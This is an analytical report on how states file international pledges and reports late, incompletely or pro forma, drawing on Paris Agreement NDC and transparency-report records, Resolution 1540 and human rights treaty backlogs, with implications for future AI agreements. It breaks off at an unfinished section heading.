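# Late, missing and pro forma national submissions under international reporting and pledging duties, and what they predict for AI agreements

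## What reporting and pledging duties require, and three ways of failing them

International reporting and pledging duties require a government to send a document to an international body by a set date. The document may be a pledge about future policy, a report on what the government has already done, or an update to a document it filed years before. Climate treaties, human rights treaties and arms control all rely on such documents.

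Lawyers call obligations of this sort procedural. A procedural duty requires a state to file, update, publish or attend something, whatever its underlying policy. A substantive duty requires it to reach a result or adopt a given policy, such as a fixed cut in emissions. A state can breach one and still meet the other. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to co-operate with Argentina and the river's joint commission while planning two mills, but had not breached its duties to protect the environment by authorising one of them, the Orion mill. The court accepted that procedural and substantive duties are linked, but held that a state must meet each separately.

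### Why negotiators bind the procedure

Negotiators often settle for procedural duties when they cannot agree on substance. The *Paris Agreement*, adopted in 2015 under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), is an example. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set legally binding emission targets for developed countries. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, recounts that a duty to "achieve" national pledges was never possible in Paris, because it would have given the pledges the same status as the Kyoto targets, which the United States, China and India had all rejected. The European Union asked instead for a duty to "implement" the pledges, which would have covered a government's efforts but not its results. The United States thought this was still too close to a duty to achieve them, but it joined the EU in backing strong duties to file pledges and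 report on them.

New Zealand had proposed something similar in 2014. The NZ Herald reported that Todd Stern, then the US climate envoy, called it the most interesting proposal on the table. States would have a binding duty to submit a "schedule" for reducing emissions, with binding rules on accounting, review and updates, but the size of the cuts would not be binding. Some countries thought this was too weak. Stern replied that they were being too purist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama administration details climate deal wish list*.

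Procedural obligations were attractive partly for domestic reasons. According to Bodansky, a US president could accept them without a new Senate vote, whereas binding targets would arguably have exceeded presidential authority. The larger aim was to increase participation, since governments that fear breaking a binding target may stay out or promise less. It is less clear whether this approach works. Regular reports make poor performance easier to spot and criticise, which increases the damage to a government's reputation. But a state can also report on time and promise little, and Bodansky (2021), in *Paris Agreement*, an introductory note for the UN's law library, observed that the first round of pledges did not put the world on course for the agreement's temperature goals.

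### The wording of three duties

The verb usually decides whether a treaty provision binds. According to Bodansky, "shall" normally creates an obligation and "should" a recommendation, while "will" tends to express what the parties expect. Governments in Paris cared enough about this distinction that the last point they settled was correcting "shall" to "should" in a sentence on developed countries' emission targets.

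Pledges under the Paris Agreement are called nationally determined contributions (NDCs). In the UNFCCC text, Article 4(2) says each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs, and Article 4(9) says each "shall communicate a nationally determined contribution every five years". The treaty gives no calendar date, but Article 4(9) binds the parties to the decision that adopted the agreement, in which they undertook to submit NDCs nine to twelve months before the relevant annual conference. Bodansky concludes that this deadline is therefore binding too. For the 2025 round, it fell on 10 February, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025).

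Each government chooses what goes into its NDC, within limits that lawyers dispute. Under Article 4(3), each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". Bodansky's 2021 note lists this as an expectation rather than a legal obligation. The International Court of Justice went further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, reading "will" as prescriptive. It classed the filing of NDCs as a procedural obligation of result, so failure to file is a breach, and added that filing for form's sake is not enough because the content also counts. The Court treated the duty to pursue domestic measures as a substantive duty of conduct, which requires a government to make its best efforts but not to guarantee that it will hit its own target. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but a government will now find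 it harder to defend an empty pledge as full compliance.

Article 13 covers reporting. Each party "shall regularly provide" an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress on its NDC. Developed countries "shall" also report the support they give to developing ones. The article uses the weaker "should" for reporting on adaptation to climate change and on the support that developing countries need and receive. In the adopting decision, the parties specified that "regularly" means at least every two years, except for the least developed countries and small island states, so the reports are called biennial transparency reports (BTRs). The two-year interval has a weaker legal basis than the NDC date because Article 13, unlike Article 4(9), does not require the parties to follow the decision. Bodansky thinks the decision may show what the parties understood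 by "regularly", without itself binding them. The parties later set 31 December 2024 as the first deadline.

If a party files nothing, the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee can open a case, ask for an explanation and discuss the obstacles. Article 15 requires it to act in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. The committee also cannot move the deadlines, as it reminded governments in 2025.

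Human rights treaties pair substantive duties with a duty to report on them. Under the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), for instance, states must give anyone who faces a criminal charge a fair hearing. In Article 40 they also "undertake to submit reports" on the measures they have adopted and the progress they have made, and "undertake" here is as binding as "shall". A state's initial report is due within one year of the covenant's entry into force for that state. Later reports are due "whenever the Committee so requests". This is the Human Rights Committee, made up of eighteen experts who serve in a personal capacity. Article 40 sets no interval for these later reports, although lawyers call them periodic, so a report is late only if it misses a date the committee has chosen. The article also requires states to mention any "factors and difficulties"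 that affect implementation and requires the committee to study the reports, but it sets no penalty for failing to submit one.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) reverses the Paris arrangement by making substantive duties binding and only requesting reports. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state. In paragraphs 1 to 3 it "decides" that all states "shall" refuse support to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, pass laws against such activity, and control the related materials. In paragraph 4 it sets up the 1540 Committee and "calls upon States to present a first report no later than six months" after the resolution's adoption, which meant by 28 October 2004.

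That wording undercuts the claim that the report is mandatory. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reverses the resolution's terms by describing all member states as "obliged" to report and using "calls upon" for the passing of laws. "Calls upon" need not settle the question in every Council resolution, since lawyers read such phrases in context, but here the context supports the same reading. The Council used "decides" and "shall" for the weapons controls a few lines earlier, and in paragraph 9 it "calls upon" states merely to promote dialogue. The 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* also lists the weapons controls as requirements and states separately that states are "called upon" to report. A state that has never filed has ignored a request, which the Council has since repeated in four further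 resolutions, but on the plain wording it has not broken a legal duty. Nearly all states filed a first report anyway, so binding language is evidently not the only thing that leads states to report.

By contrast, the Council set no deadline for the weapons controls, so technically no state is ever in breach for being slow (Asada 2021).

### Late, missing and pro forma

A late submission is a document filed after its deadline. A missing submission is a document that was due and that the state has not filed by the date of the count. It becomes a late submission on the day it arrives. Anyone with a register and a calendar can find both. (For Resolution 1540 the words apply more loosely, since the deadline is only a date the Council asked for.)

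A pro forma submission meets the filing duty but adds little or no usable information. It can't be identified from a register alone, so someone has to read it. How easily a reader can judge it depends on the rules about content. An NDC must come with "the information necessary for clarity, transparency and understanding", so a reader can check it against that requirement. The 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* impose no template and leave the format and contents to each state, so a one-paragraph letter is a valid first report.

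It is sometimes unclear whether a document is missing. In 2025, members of the Paris compliance committee disagreed about what makes an NDC "successive", according to the UNFCCC report. Some wanted it to have a later end date than the current pledge. Others would accept a pledge that went beyond the current one in some other way, and others referred to the five-year cycle and the global stocktake, the parties' regular review of collective progress. A government that tightens its target but keeps its 2030 end date would therefore have submitted a successive NDC under the second view but not the first.

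### Four measures and an invented register

Four figures summarise most filing records:

- **On-time rate** = states that filed by the deadline ÷ states under the duty
- **Ever-filed rate** = states that have filed at least once, however late ÷ states under the duty
- **Up-to-date rate** = states with nothing overdue on the day of the count ÷ states under the duty
- **Median delay** = the middle value of all delays in order of length, where a delay is the filing date minus the deadline, and zero for a punctual filing

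Suppose ten states each owe a report at the end of 2020 and another at the end of 2022, and someone inspects the register of their submissions on 31 December 2023.

| State | Report due 31 December 2020 | Report due 31 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A | on time | on time |
| B | on time | on time |
| C | on time | 5 months late |
| D | on time | missing |
| E | 3 months late | 8 months late |
| F | 6 months late | missing |
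| G | 10 months late | missing |
| H | 14 months late | missing |
| I | 30 months late | missing |
| J | missing | missing |

Nine of the ten have filed something, so the ever-filed rate is 90%. The on-time rate is 40% for the 2020 report and 20% for the 2022 report. Only A, B, C and E have nothing overdue, so the up-to-date rate is 40%. Among the reports that arrived, the median delay is 3 months for 2020 and 2.5 months for 2022.

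A treaty secretariat could accurately announce that nine in ten states have taken part and that the typical delay is shrinking, while a critic could accurately reply that on-time filing has halved and that six in ten states are overdue.

The median delay is the easiest of the four measures to misread, because it leaves out states that never file. The 2022 figure improved only because the slow states dropped out of the calculation. Counting missing reports as later than all the others raises the 2020 median to 4.5 months. On the same basis, the 2022 median exceeds twelve months, but its exact value is not yet known because more than half the states have filed nothing. None of the four measures detects pro forma filing, so every figure above would be the same if both of A's reports were blank apart from the title page.

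### Which states, and on what day

The denominator should contain only the states under the duty. Suppose that H, I and J are small island states for which the deadlines are optional. Excluding them leaves seven states and raises the ever-filed rate to 100% and the up-to-date rate to 57%, without any new filings. Removing all three from the denominator but leaving H and I in the numerator would give nine filers among seven states, or 129%.

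In April 2025 the Paris compliance committee counted 37 parties with a mandatory biennial transparency report missing. It did not regard the deadline as mandatory for the least developed countries and small island states, so subtracting 37 from the 195 parties does not give the number that filed. Comparisons between regimes have a related problem, because the civil and political rights covenant binds only the states that joined it, while the Security Council addressed Resolution 1540 to every state.

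The date of the count matters as much. On 30 December 2022, the day before the deadline for the later report, eight of the ten invented states were up to date. Two days later only two were, and by the end of 2023 four were. The up-to-date rate drops at every deadline and recovers as late documents come in, so the record looks better just before a deadline than just after it. The ever-filed rate can only rise while membership stays the same, so it is often used to report good news. The on-time rate is fixed once the deadline has passed, and it is the safest of the four for comparing rounds.

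The verb used to define a duty, like the date chosen for the count, can change how many parties appear to comply. In July 2025 the compliance committee found that all 195 parties had "maintained" an NDC, since each had one in the registry covering the current period, although 163 had not yet communicated the new one due that February.

### What AI duties would ask of a state

An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could require a government to submit a report, an updated policy or both. A reporting duty might cover its AI laws, the most capable systems that companies develop on its territory, and serious accidents or misuse. A policy-update duty would require it to revise and resubmit a national policy or pledge, such as its AI strategy, at set intervals. Either task needs a ministry with staff to do it, and reporting on private developers also needs some legal means of getting information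 from them. Governments reporting on climate can follow inventory methods that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has accepted, but the drafters of an AI agreement would have to pick or write their own methods. They would also have to choose how often governments must submit. The five-year NDC cycle would span several generations of AI models, while a much shorter one would give each state more deadlines to miss.

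## Climate pledges and climate reports: what the registers show

Thirteen of the Paris Agreement's 195 parties had filed a new NDC by the deadline of 10 February 2025, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief. By 18 November 2026, 167 had. The Paris compliance committee counts the pledges in the UN registry at each meeting, so its counts show how the round progressed.

### The 2025 pledge round, date by date

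| Date | Parties that had filed | Parties missing | New filings per 30 days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 18 | 177 | – |
| 4 April 2025 | 24 | 171 | 3 |
| 18 July 2025 | 32 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 October 2025 | 65 | 130 | 13 |
| 10 November 2025 (COP30 opens) | 113 | 82 | 37 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | 67 | 9 |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 | 55 | 4 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 | 45 | 3 |
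| August 2026 | 154 | 40 | about 3 |
| 18 November 2026 (during COP31) | 167 | 27 | about 5 |

COP is the parties' annual conference. The committee's counts for 2025 come from its annual report, published by the UNFCCC. Its counts for 2026 come from the UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026) and *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026). Of the other rows, the first is a derived figure and the rest are registry counts taken between meetings.

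News reports at the time put the number of punctual parties at 10, 13 or 15. The committee's figures imply 18. It found that 171 parties had not filed a new NDC as of 4 April, leaving 24 that had, and it recognised six of those as late. The news counts probably differ partly because a pledge sent on the last day may take a while to appear in the registry.

The committee's number is probably higher because its test was looser. It reasoned that a new NDC must at least date from after 13 December 2023, when governments adopted the outcome of the first global stocktake. Some members also noted that the parties had only encouraged an end date of 2035. Journalists were mostly looking for new 2035 targets. The committee could therefore count a government that revised its 2030 target during 2024 as on time, while a newspaper counted it as missing. The on-time rate was 9% by the committee's count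 and 7% by Carbon Brief's, so the choice of test makes little difference.

The median delay was about nine months. The median party, 98th of 195, filed between 3 October and 10 November 2025. It was probably a member of the European Union, which filed a single pledge in the first week of November for its 27 member states and itself, 28 parties in all. Excluding the parties that have still not filed changes the median little, because the middle party of the 167 that did file also filed in those weeks.

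The committee counted 65 parties with new pledges in October 2025 and 75 more by March 2026, but its total was 139, not 140. The difference is the United States, which filed a pledge in December 2024 under President Biden and then left the agreement under President Trump. Its departure reduced both the number of parties with new pledges and the total number of parties by one.

The latest count of parties with new NDCs is 167. It comes from UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a version of the main political decision for COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in which the presidency proposed to commend those parties and urge the others to file as soon as possible. Governments never adopted the text. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" in the final hours. Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress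 Emerge from COP31*, traced the breakdown to divisions over fossil fuels, climate finance and the future of a just transition. These disagreements are no reason to doubt the count. If the agreement still had 194 parties, 86% had filed new NDCs and 27 parties had not, twenty-one months after the deadline.

### Counting emissions instead of parties

A count of parties gives Tuvalu the same weight as China, and measuring by share of emissions gives a different picture at almost every stage of the round. The 13 parties that Carbon Brief listed as on time produced about a sixth of the world's greenhouse gases. The UNFCCC secretariat adds up the effect of all new pledges in a yearly synthesis report. The 64 parties that had filed by the report's cut-off of 30 September 2025 covered about 30% of emissions. When COP30 opened in Belém, Brazil, six weeks later, the share had risen to 69%.

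Filings by China and the EU account for most of that jump. China's president announced a 2035 target at a UN summit in September, but the government did not file the pledge until early November, within days of the EU. A statement such as "two thirds of countries have not filed" can therefore mislead readers about emissions. In October 2025, the countries that had not filed made up two thirds of all countries and produced two thirds of emissions. By mid-November, over 40% of countries had still not filed, but they produced less than a third of emissions.

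The share of emissions covered then stalled, rising only two percentage points as some forty more parties filed. By August 2026, 154 parties had filed, covering 71% of emissions, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), an AFP story on the secretariat's next synthesis. Most of the additional parties are small emitters, and the United States, which produces more than a tenth of the world's emissions, had meanwhile dropped out of the total.

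Missing pledges also made the collective estimate less reliable. In October 2025 the secretariat had to model the pledges it did not have, and it estimated that emissions would fall by 10% by 2035. Governments used this estimate in the COP30 negotiations. In the following year's estimate, which included far more submitted pledges and excluded the United States, the secretariat put the cut at 6%. Both figures are far below the cut of about 60% that scientists think is necessary to limit warming to 1.5°C.

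### Why filings bunched in September and November

Eight parties filed in the fifteen weeks between April and July 2025. Another 33 filed over the next eleven weeks, doubling the total. No legal deadline fell in that period.

A few days before the February deadline, Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate secretariat, said publicly that it made sense for governments to take a little more time if this improved their climate plans. He asked for the plans by September at the latest so that his staff could include them in the synthesis report. Many more parties met this date than the legal deadline in February. The secretariat's cut-off prompted submissions, but the UN summit on 24 September, where leaders could announce targets, also encouraged governments to submit by then, and there is no good way to separate the two effects.

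The larger surge came just before COP30. In the 39 days from 2 October to 10 November, 48 parties filed, a rate of 37 a month. This overstates how many governments hurried, because 28 of those parties filed through a single EU document. The other 20 filed at a rate of about 15 a month, still several times the spring pace. Filing slowed within weeks of the conference, and only a dozen parties filed between the new year and late March.

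COP31 may also have prompted filings, although only about five a month arrived in the run-up, when few parties still had to file. Of the 45 parties missing on 10 July 2026, 18 (40%) filed in the nineteen weeks to 18 November. In the preceding fifteen weeks, 10 of 55 (18%) had filed. The later rate is higher even after allowing for the longer period, but the numbers are small, and the compliance committee was also pressing these parties at the time.

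### The rounds of 2015 and 2020

Countries submitted their first pledges before the Paris Agreement existed. In 2013 the parties to the UNFCCC invited one another to submit "intended" contributions well ahead of the Paris conference of December 2015, and by March 2015 if they were ready. Only a handful did so by March. By 1 October, the cutoff for the secretariat's synthesis, 147 parties had filed, which accounted for about 86% of global emissions. More than 180 had filed by the end of the conference.

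Almost exactly ten years later, with a treaty duty in force, the figure was 65. In 2015 a pledge was close to a condition of joining a new agreement that most governments wanted, and a first pledge did not have to improve on an earlier one, so it would be rash to blame the binding duty for the lower figure. Still, by the start of October, an invitation backed by a deadline and a summit had drawn pledges from more than twice as many parties as the legal obligation later did. Part of the gap is due to the EU and its member states, which had filed their joint pledge by that date in 2015 but not in 2025. Counted by document instead of by party, there were 119 pledges in 2015 and about 65 in 2025.

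Under the nine-to-twelve-month rule, the next deadline fell in February 2020, nine months before COP26 was due to open in Glasgow. Three parties met it. The pandemic then delayed the conference by a year. By the end of 2020, 75 parties had filed new or updated pledges, covering about 30% of emissions. The total reached 113 by the end of July 2021, 143 by 12 October and 151 by 2 November, as COP26 was beginning.

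Whether the 2025 round went better or worse than this depends on where the clock starts. Counting from the deadline, it went better:

| | 2020 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 3 | 18 |
| About 11 months after the deadline | 75 | 128 |
| About 21 months after the deadline | 151 | 167 |
| At the opening of the related summit | 151 | 113 |

When COP30 opened, 38 fewer parties had submitted a pledge than when COP26 opened. The pandemic distorts both comparisons, because it gave governments a good reason to be late in 2020 and then delayed COP26 by a year, which gave them more time to catch up. The rules also differed slightly between the rounds. The Paris decision asked parties whose pledges already ran to 2030 to "communicate or update" them by 2020, and some took this to mean that the old pledge could stand. A party missing from the 2020 column was therefore not always in default.

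In all three rounds, filings clustered before the cut-off date for a synthesis report or before a summit, whether countries had been invited to file or were required to by treaty. Few countries filed in response to the legal deadline.

### The first transparency reports

Countries did much better with the first BTRs, which were due on 31 December 2024. The table shows the least developed countries and small island states separately because the deadline was optional for them.

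| Date | Bound parties with everything filed | Bound parties with something missing | Least developed and small island states that had filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 (deadline) | 72 of 120 | 48 | 13 of 75 |
| 4 April 2025 | 83 of 120 | 37 | 14 |
| 18 July 2025 | 87 of 120 | 33 | 16 |
| 2 October 2025 | 92 of 120 | 28 | 17 |
| 27 March 2026 | 104 of 119 | 15 | 26 |
| 10 July 2026 | 105 of 119 | 14 | 28 |

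In April 2025 the committee found that 37 of the 120 bound parties were missing at least one mandatory item. It recognised 11 of the other 83 as late, which leaves 72 (60%) that filed on time, compared with 9% for the pledges. The median delay was zero because more than half the bound parties filed on time. By July 2026 the up-to-date rate was 88%.

Thirty of the 37 lacked an emissions inventory and 33 lacked the information on progress towards their NDC, so at least 26 lacked both. Negotiators at COP31 put the total number of first BTRs at 140, seven more than the combined July total for countries that had to file and those that could choose to. They did not give separate figures for the two groups, and the total may include incomplete reports that the committee would not count.

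The BTR figures leave out 75 states, mostly poor or very small, for which reporting is optional. This could explain only a small part of the gap between the on-time rates for reports and pledges. Even if all 18 punctual pledges had come from the 120 parties bound to report, only 15% of that group would have pledged on time. Adding all 75 optional filers to the reporting figures gives 85 punctual reports from 195 parties, or 44%.

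The difference between the two documents is a better explanation. A BTR mostly describes what has already happened, and officials can compile much of it from data their ministries hold. Many governments had also written similar reports under earlier UNFCCC rules. An NDC commits a government to a target for the next decade, so it usually needs agreement between ministries and often a cabinet decision. Governments may also gain by waiting to see what others promise, but they gain little by waiting to see another country's inventory.

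A missing pledge also causes little immediate inconvenience. In March 2026, 55 parties had not filed a new NDC, but the committee found that all but one still had an older pledge in force. However, no older document fills the gap left by a missing BTR.

The BTRs also had a clearer deadline. The parties had fixed 31 December 2024 years in advance, while the NDC deadline has to be worked out backwards from the opening of a conference. In 2025, some committee members said that a clear and explicit deadline for the next round of NDCs was critically important. The committee has since calculated that it will fall on 11 February 2030, unless the parties decide otherwise. A clear date may well help, but the BTRs differ from the NDCs in too many other ways for their record to show how much.

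Another report due on the same day in 2024 covers the climate finance that developed countries project they will provide. Twelve parties had filed it by October 2025. Committee members could not agree on which parties must file. Some would go by the list of developed countries attached to the UNFCCC in 1992, and others by whether a party describes itself as developed in its own BTR. Without an agreed list, there is no usable on-time rate or count of missing reports.

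The second BTRs are due on 31 December 2026. That deadline will be the first chance to see whether parties keep reporting after the first round. Many parties will have to write their second report before the peer discussion of their first.

### How the compliance committee handles a missing document

C2ES, a US climate policy think tank, lists four ways for a matter to come before the committee. A party can refer itself. The committee can open a case when a party fails to file a mandatory document or to take part in the peer discussion of reports. It can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a party's report and the reporting rules, but only if that party consents. It can also look at systemic problems that affect many parties. Nearly all of the committee's cases so far concern missing documents.

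Before each meeting the secretariat gives the committee an up-to-date list of filings. The committee opens a case for every party whose document is still missing when the meeting ends. In April 2025 it opened none for the six parties that had filed their NDCs late or for the eleven with late BTRs. A government that files two months late can therefore avoid the procedure altogether. The committee opened 208 cases at that meeting, 171 over pledges and 37 over reports. There were only 195 parties, so at least 13 must have had both.

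The committee then notifies the party's national focal point, the office that handles its dealings with the UNFCCC. It asks what is delaying the document, when it will arrive and whether the party wants help. In 2025 the committee gave parties until 22 September to reply, more than five months after opening the cases, and offered to discuss extensions with those that wanted them.

By July 2025, 23 parties had replied about their pledges. UNFCCC's *Report of the 15th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2025) adds replies "on behalf of" 63 parties by 2 October, so some may have been joint letters. Parties mentioned shortages of money, data and staff, among other difficulties. The committee wrote back to each party and urged it to file by the date it had given, or otherwise as soon as possible.

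A party can also ask for a consultation. Four did so for the October 2025 meeting and spoke to the committee online, because there was no money to meet in person. Representatives of the climate funds and training bodies joined when a party requested it. One of the four had filed its NDC by the following March. Another party asked for a consultation but did not confirm that it would attend.

If none of this works, the committee's rules let it recommend an action plan or issue a formal finding of fact. In July 2026 its members were still considering how to use such measures. They had also commissioned a guide to resources for preparing NDCs and BTRs, which the committee now sends with its letters.

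A case closes when the document arrives. By 10 July 2026, 126 of the 171 pledge cases and 23 of the 37 reporting cases had closed.

### The parties that never answered

More than 45 parties had not replied by October 2025. By March 2026, 28 still had not, and the committee decided to write to each of them. It also discussed whether its July report should name any party that had neither filed nor replied by then. Members disagreed and put off the decision.

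In July, 12 such parties remained. Members disagreed again and settled on inviting the 12 to a consultation at the September meeting, where they would decide whether to name them in the annual report, depending on how they responded. UNFCCC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) lists the annual report for the meeting of 1–4 September. As of the July report, the committee had not named any party.

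The meeting reports mention "divergent views" without explaining them, and the committee discusses individual cases in private, but the likely arguments are easy to guess. A member who opposes naming could point out that the committee's mandate is non-punitive and that a government in the middle of a civil war may have nobody to answer the letter. A member in favour could reply that stating a fact is not a punishment and that the committee's rules already provide for findings of fact.

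The secrecy protects less than it seems to, because the NDC registry is public and anyone can compare it with the list of parties to find out which are missing. Journalists routinely do this. For example, Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* identified Oman as having published its pledge after the July meeting. But outsiders can't tell which of the missing parties ignored the committee and which explained themselves. Publishing the 12 names would reveal that, and it would let a government that replied in good faith distinguish itself from one that did not reply.

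### Letters or the calendar?

The secretariat credits the committee with some of the later filings. Its summary of the year's work, *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (UNFCCC, 2026), describes the March meeting as a chance for the committee to "see firsthand the results of its work" and lists the 75 new NDCs and 13 mandatory reports that had arrived since October. At that meeting, the secretariat's legal director, Christine Adam, said the committee's efforts had helped resolve 50 cases in 2025.

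The number 50 is correct. It is the sum of the 41 pledges and nine reports that arrived between April and October 2025 from parties with open cases. But it is weak evidence that the letters had an effect, because a case closes when the document arrives, whether or not a letter prompted it.

The timing mostly suggests that scheduled events, rather than the committee's notifications, prompted the filings. The pace fell slightly after the cases opened in April 2025, to eight pledges in fifteen weeks, when a quick response to notifications would have raised it. The surge between July and October fits either explanation, because the committee's reply date of 22 September fell within days of the UN summit and the synthesis cut-off. The following winter is more informative, because 75 parties filed pledges between October and March while the committee received one reply to its letters about them.

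Many governments seem to have filed without answering the committee's letters. Over those months, the number of parties that had neither filed nor replied fell from more than 45 to 28, although at most three parties wrote to the committee. At least 15 must therefore have filed without replying. A letter may have prompted some of them to file. But the letters probably do not explain much of the overall pattern, because pledges also bunched before the October cut-off and the Paris conference in 2015, when there was no compliance committee to send letters.

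The committee's record looks better on reporting. Least developed and small island states received no letters about BTRs, because theirs were optional, so they offer a rough comparison group. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 13 of the 28 bound parties with something missing (46%) completed their filings. Nine of the 58 optional filers that had not yet reported (16%) did so in the same period. Both groups sped up around the time of COP30, but the bound parties' rate was nearly three times as high.

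These groups differed in more than whether they received letters, though. The bound parties had a legal duty and, on average, much larger administrations. They were also subject to a rule that the secretariat arranges for a party to appear in the peer discussion even if it still has no report twelve months after the deadline. The twelve months ended on 31 December 2025, in the middle of the same period. The committee notified every bound party with a missing report, so no group had the duty without the letter.

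Some governments answered when the committee wrote to them individually. The committee agreed on these letters in March 2026, and by July it had received 16 replies about pledges and the number of silent parties had fallen by 16. Only ten parties filed an NDC over those months. Some governments had missed the dates they had earlier given for their pledge or report, and the committee decided to write to them again.

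## Human rights reports: overdue filings and a review system that cannot keep up

Governments keep up with human rights reports much less reliably than with climate reports. The Secretary-General counted 483 overdue reports at the end of 2023, owed by 143 of 197 states, in the United Nations' *Situation du système des organes conventionnels des droits de l'homme* (2024). Only 27% of states had nothing overdue, whereas 88% of the parties bound to file a first climate transparency report had done so by July 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because a state can owe human rights reports under eight or more agreements at once. The committees that read the reports were also behind, with 373 reports awaiting review.

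### From the first report to the next deadline

A state's first deadline comes a year or two after it joins a treaty. It then owes an initial report on its laws and practice in every area that the treaty covers. Periodic reports follow, mostly on what has changed since the last one. Nine committees of independent experts, the treaty bodies, read them. (A tenth, on the prevention of torture, mainly works by visiting countries.)

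When a report arrives, the committee sends the government a list of questions, and the government replies in writing. Campaign groups and national human rights institutions submit their own accounts. Government officials then answer the committee's questions in a public meeting, usually in Geneva. The committee then publishes its recommendations, normally with a date for the next report. Several committees offer a simplified procedure, in which the government's answers to their questions serve as the report.

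Each treaty has its own timetable. States must report every two years under the convention on racial discrimination and at least every four years under the women's convention. A state that had joined eight treaties with four-year intervals would owe two reports a year on average, each with its own questions and meeting.

The up-to-date rate is a severe measure because a government can meet most of its deadlines and still count as overdue. Suppose a state has joined eight treaties and has an 85% chance of being up to date with each. If those chances are independent, its chance of having nothing overdue is 0.85⁸, or about 27%. Real delays are not independent, since the same few officials may write every report.

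### Overdue reports since 2000

| Date of count | Overdue reports | States with nothing overdue |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2000 (six treaties) | 1,237 | 6 of 193 (3%) |
| About 2019 | 569 | under a fifth |
| 31 December 2021 | 591 | 30 (15%) |
| 31 December 2023 | 483 | 54 of 197 (27%) |

The first row comes from the United Nations' *Status of the International Human Rights Instruments* (2000), a country-by-country table. Of the six states with nothing overdue, Finland and Kyrgyzstan had joined all six treaties, while the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Oman and Palau had joined only one each.

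The fall from 1,237 to 483 exaggerates the improvement, because the UN counted every missed report separately in 2000, while later totals appear to count a state at most once per treaty. In 2000, Sierra Leone had missed 13 reports under the racial discrimination convention and Liberia 12, and that convention accounted for 432 of the total. Counting each state once per treaty reduces the 2000 total to about 655. The six treaties had 916 memberships between them, so states were behind on roughly seven in ten.

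By the end of 2023, the overdue share was below four in ten. States had 483 overdue reports, including some under other agreements, and had joined the eight treaties that require repeated reports a combined total of roughly 1,300 times. That is a real improvement, though most of it had happened by about 2019.

The Secretary-General also described the change between 2021 and 2023 as a clear improvement. (The 2021 figures contain a small error, since the 30 states with nothing overdue and the 169 with something overdue add up to 199.) But states submitted fewer reports, an average of 116 a year in 2020–2023, down from 135 in 2018–2021, so the overdue total must have fallen because fewer reports became overdue. States filed 223 overdue reports in 2022 and 2023, and the total fell by 108, so about 115 other reports must have become overdue in those two years, or somewhat more if committees cleared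 some entries by reviewing states without a report.

The committees' own delays probably explain part of this. A committee usually sets the next deadline when it finishes a review, so a government whose report is still awaiting review has no new report due and counts as up to date, even if the report is three years old.

The UN totals do not include an on-time rate, but on-time reports must be rare. The committees received 223 overdue reports in those two years, nearly as many as the total number of reports they receive in two average years.

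The Secretary-General's sixth survey was due at the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Меры, принятые с целью осуществления резолюции 9/8 Совета по правам человека* (2025). The chairs of the treaty bodies gave the Assembly newer figures that autumn, mostly on the bodies' own delays.

### Missing first reports

At the end of 2023, 208 initial reports and 275 periodic reports were overdue, 483 in total. Two years earlier, 226 initial and 365 periodic reports were overdue. The number of overdue periodic reports therefore fell by a quarter, while the number of overdue initial reports fell by only 8%.

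Failing to submit an initial report is more serious than submitting a later one late. A government that is late with its fourth report has already answered the committee's questions three times, and the committee can compare its present conduct with those answers. Without an initial report, the committee has no official account from the state, which escapes review under that treaty unless the committee reviews it without one. The initial report is also the hardest to write because it has to cover the whole treaty.

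Some of the 208 overdue reports may have been only a few months late, because states keep joining treaties and each new membership requires an initial report. For example, a 2023 UN campaign had contributed to 28 new ratifications by May 2024, although not all human rights agreements require reports. The UN totals count a report one month late the same as one twenty years late, so they cannot be used to calculate a median delay.

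### How long the queue is

The backlog consists of reports that states have filed but the committees have not yet examined. It fell from 441 at the end of 2021 to 373 at the end of 2023. The committees examined 133 reports in 2022 and 139 in 2023, an average of 136 a year. At that rate they would need 2.74 years to clear the backlog, according to the 2024 United Nations report.

That figure assumes that no new reports arrive, as the Secretary-General acknowledged. Over those two years the backlog shrank by 34 reports a year, and at that pace it would take eleven years to clear. If reports arrived at the 2020–2023 average of 116 a year, the committees would reduce the backlog by only about 20 a year and need about eighteen years to clear it.

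*UNGA81* (2026), a report on the chairs' speeches from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva-based advocacy group, gives a different figure for 2023. It puts the time needed to clear the backlog at two years in 2023 and almost four in 2026. The later figure is plausible, but the earlier one does not fit the UN's own numbers and may be 2.74 years rounded down. If the 2023 figure is 2.74 years, the time needed has risen by less than half instead of nearly doubling.

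At least one committee has more reports waiting for review than states that are late in filing. In May 2025, the women's rights committee had 33 reports waiting, while ten states were overdue with periodic reports, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN’s walls*.

### If every state filed on time

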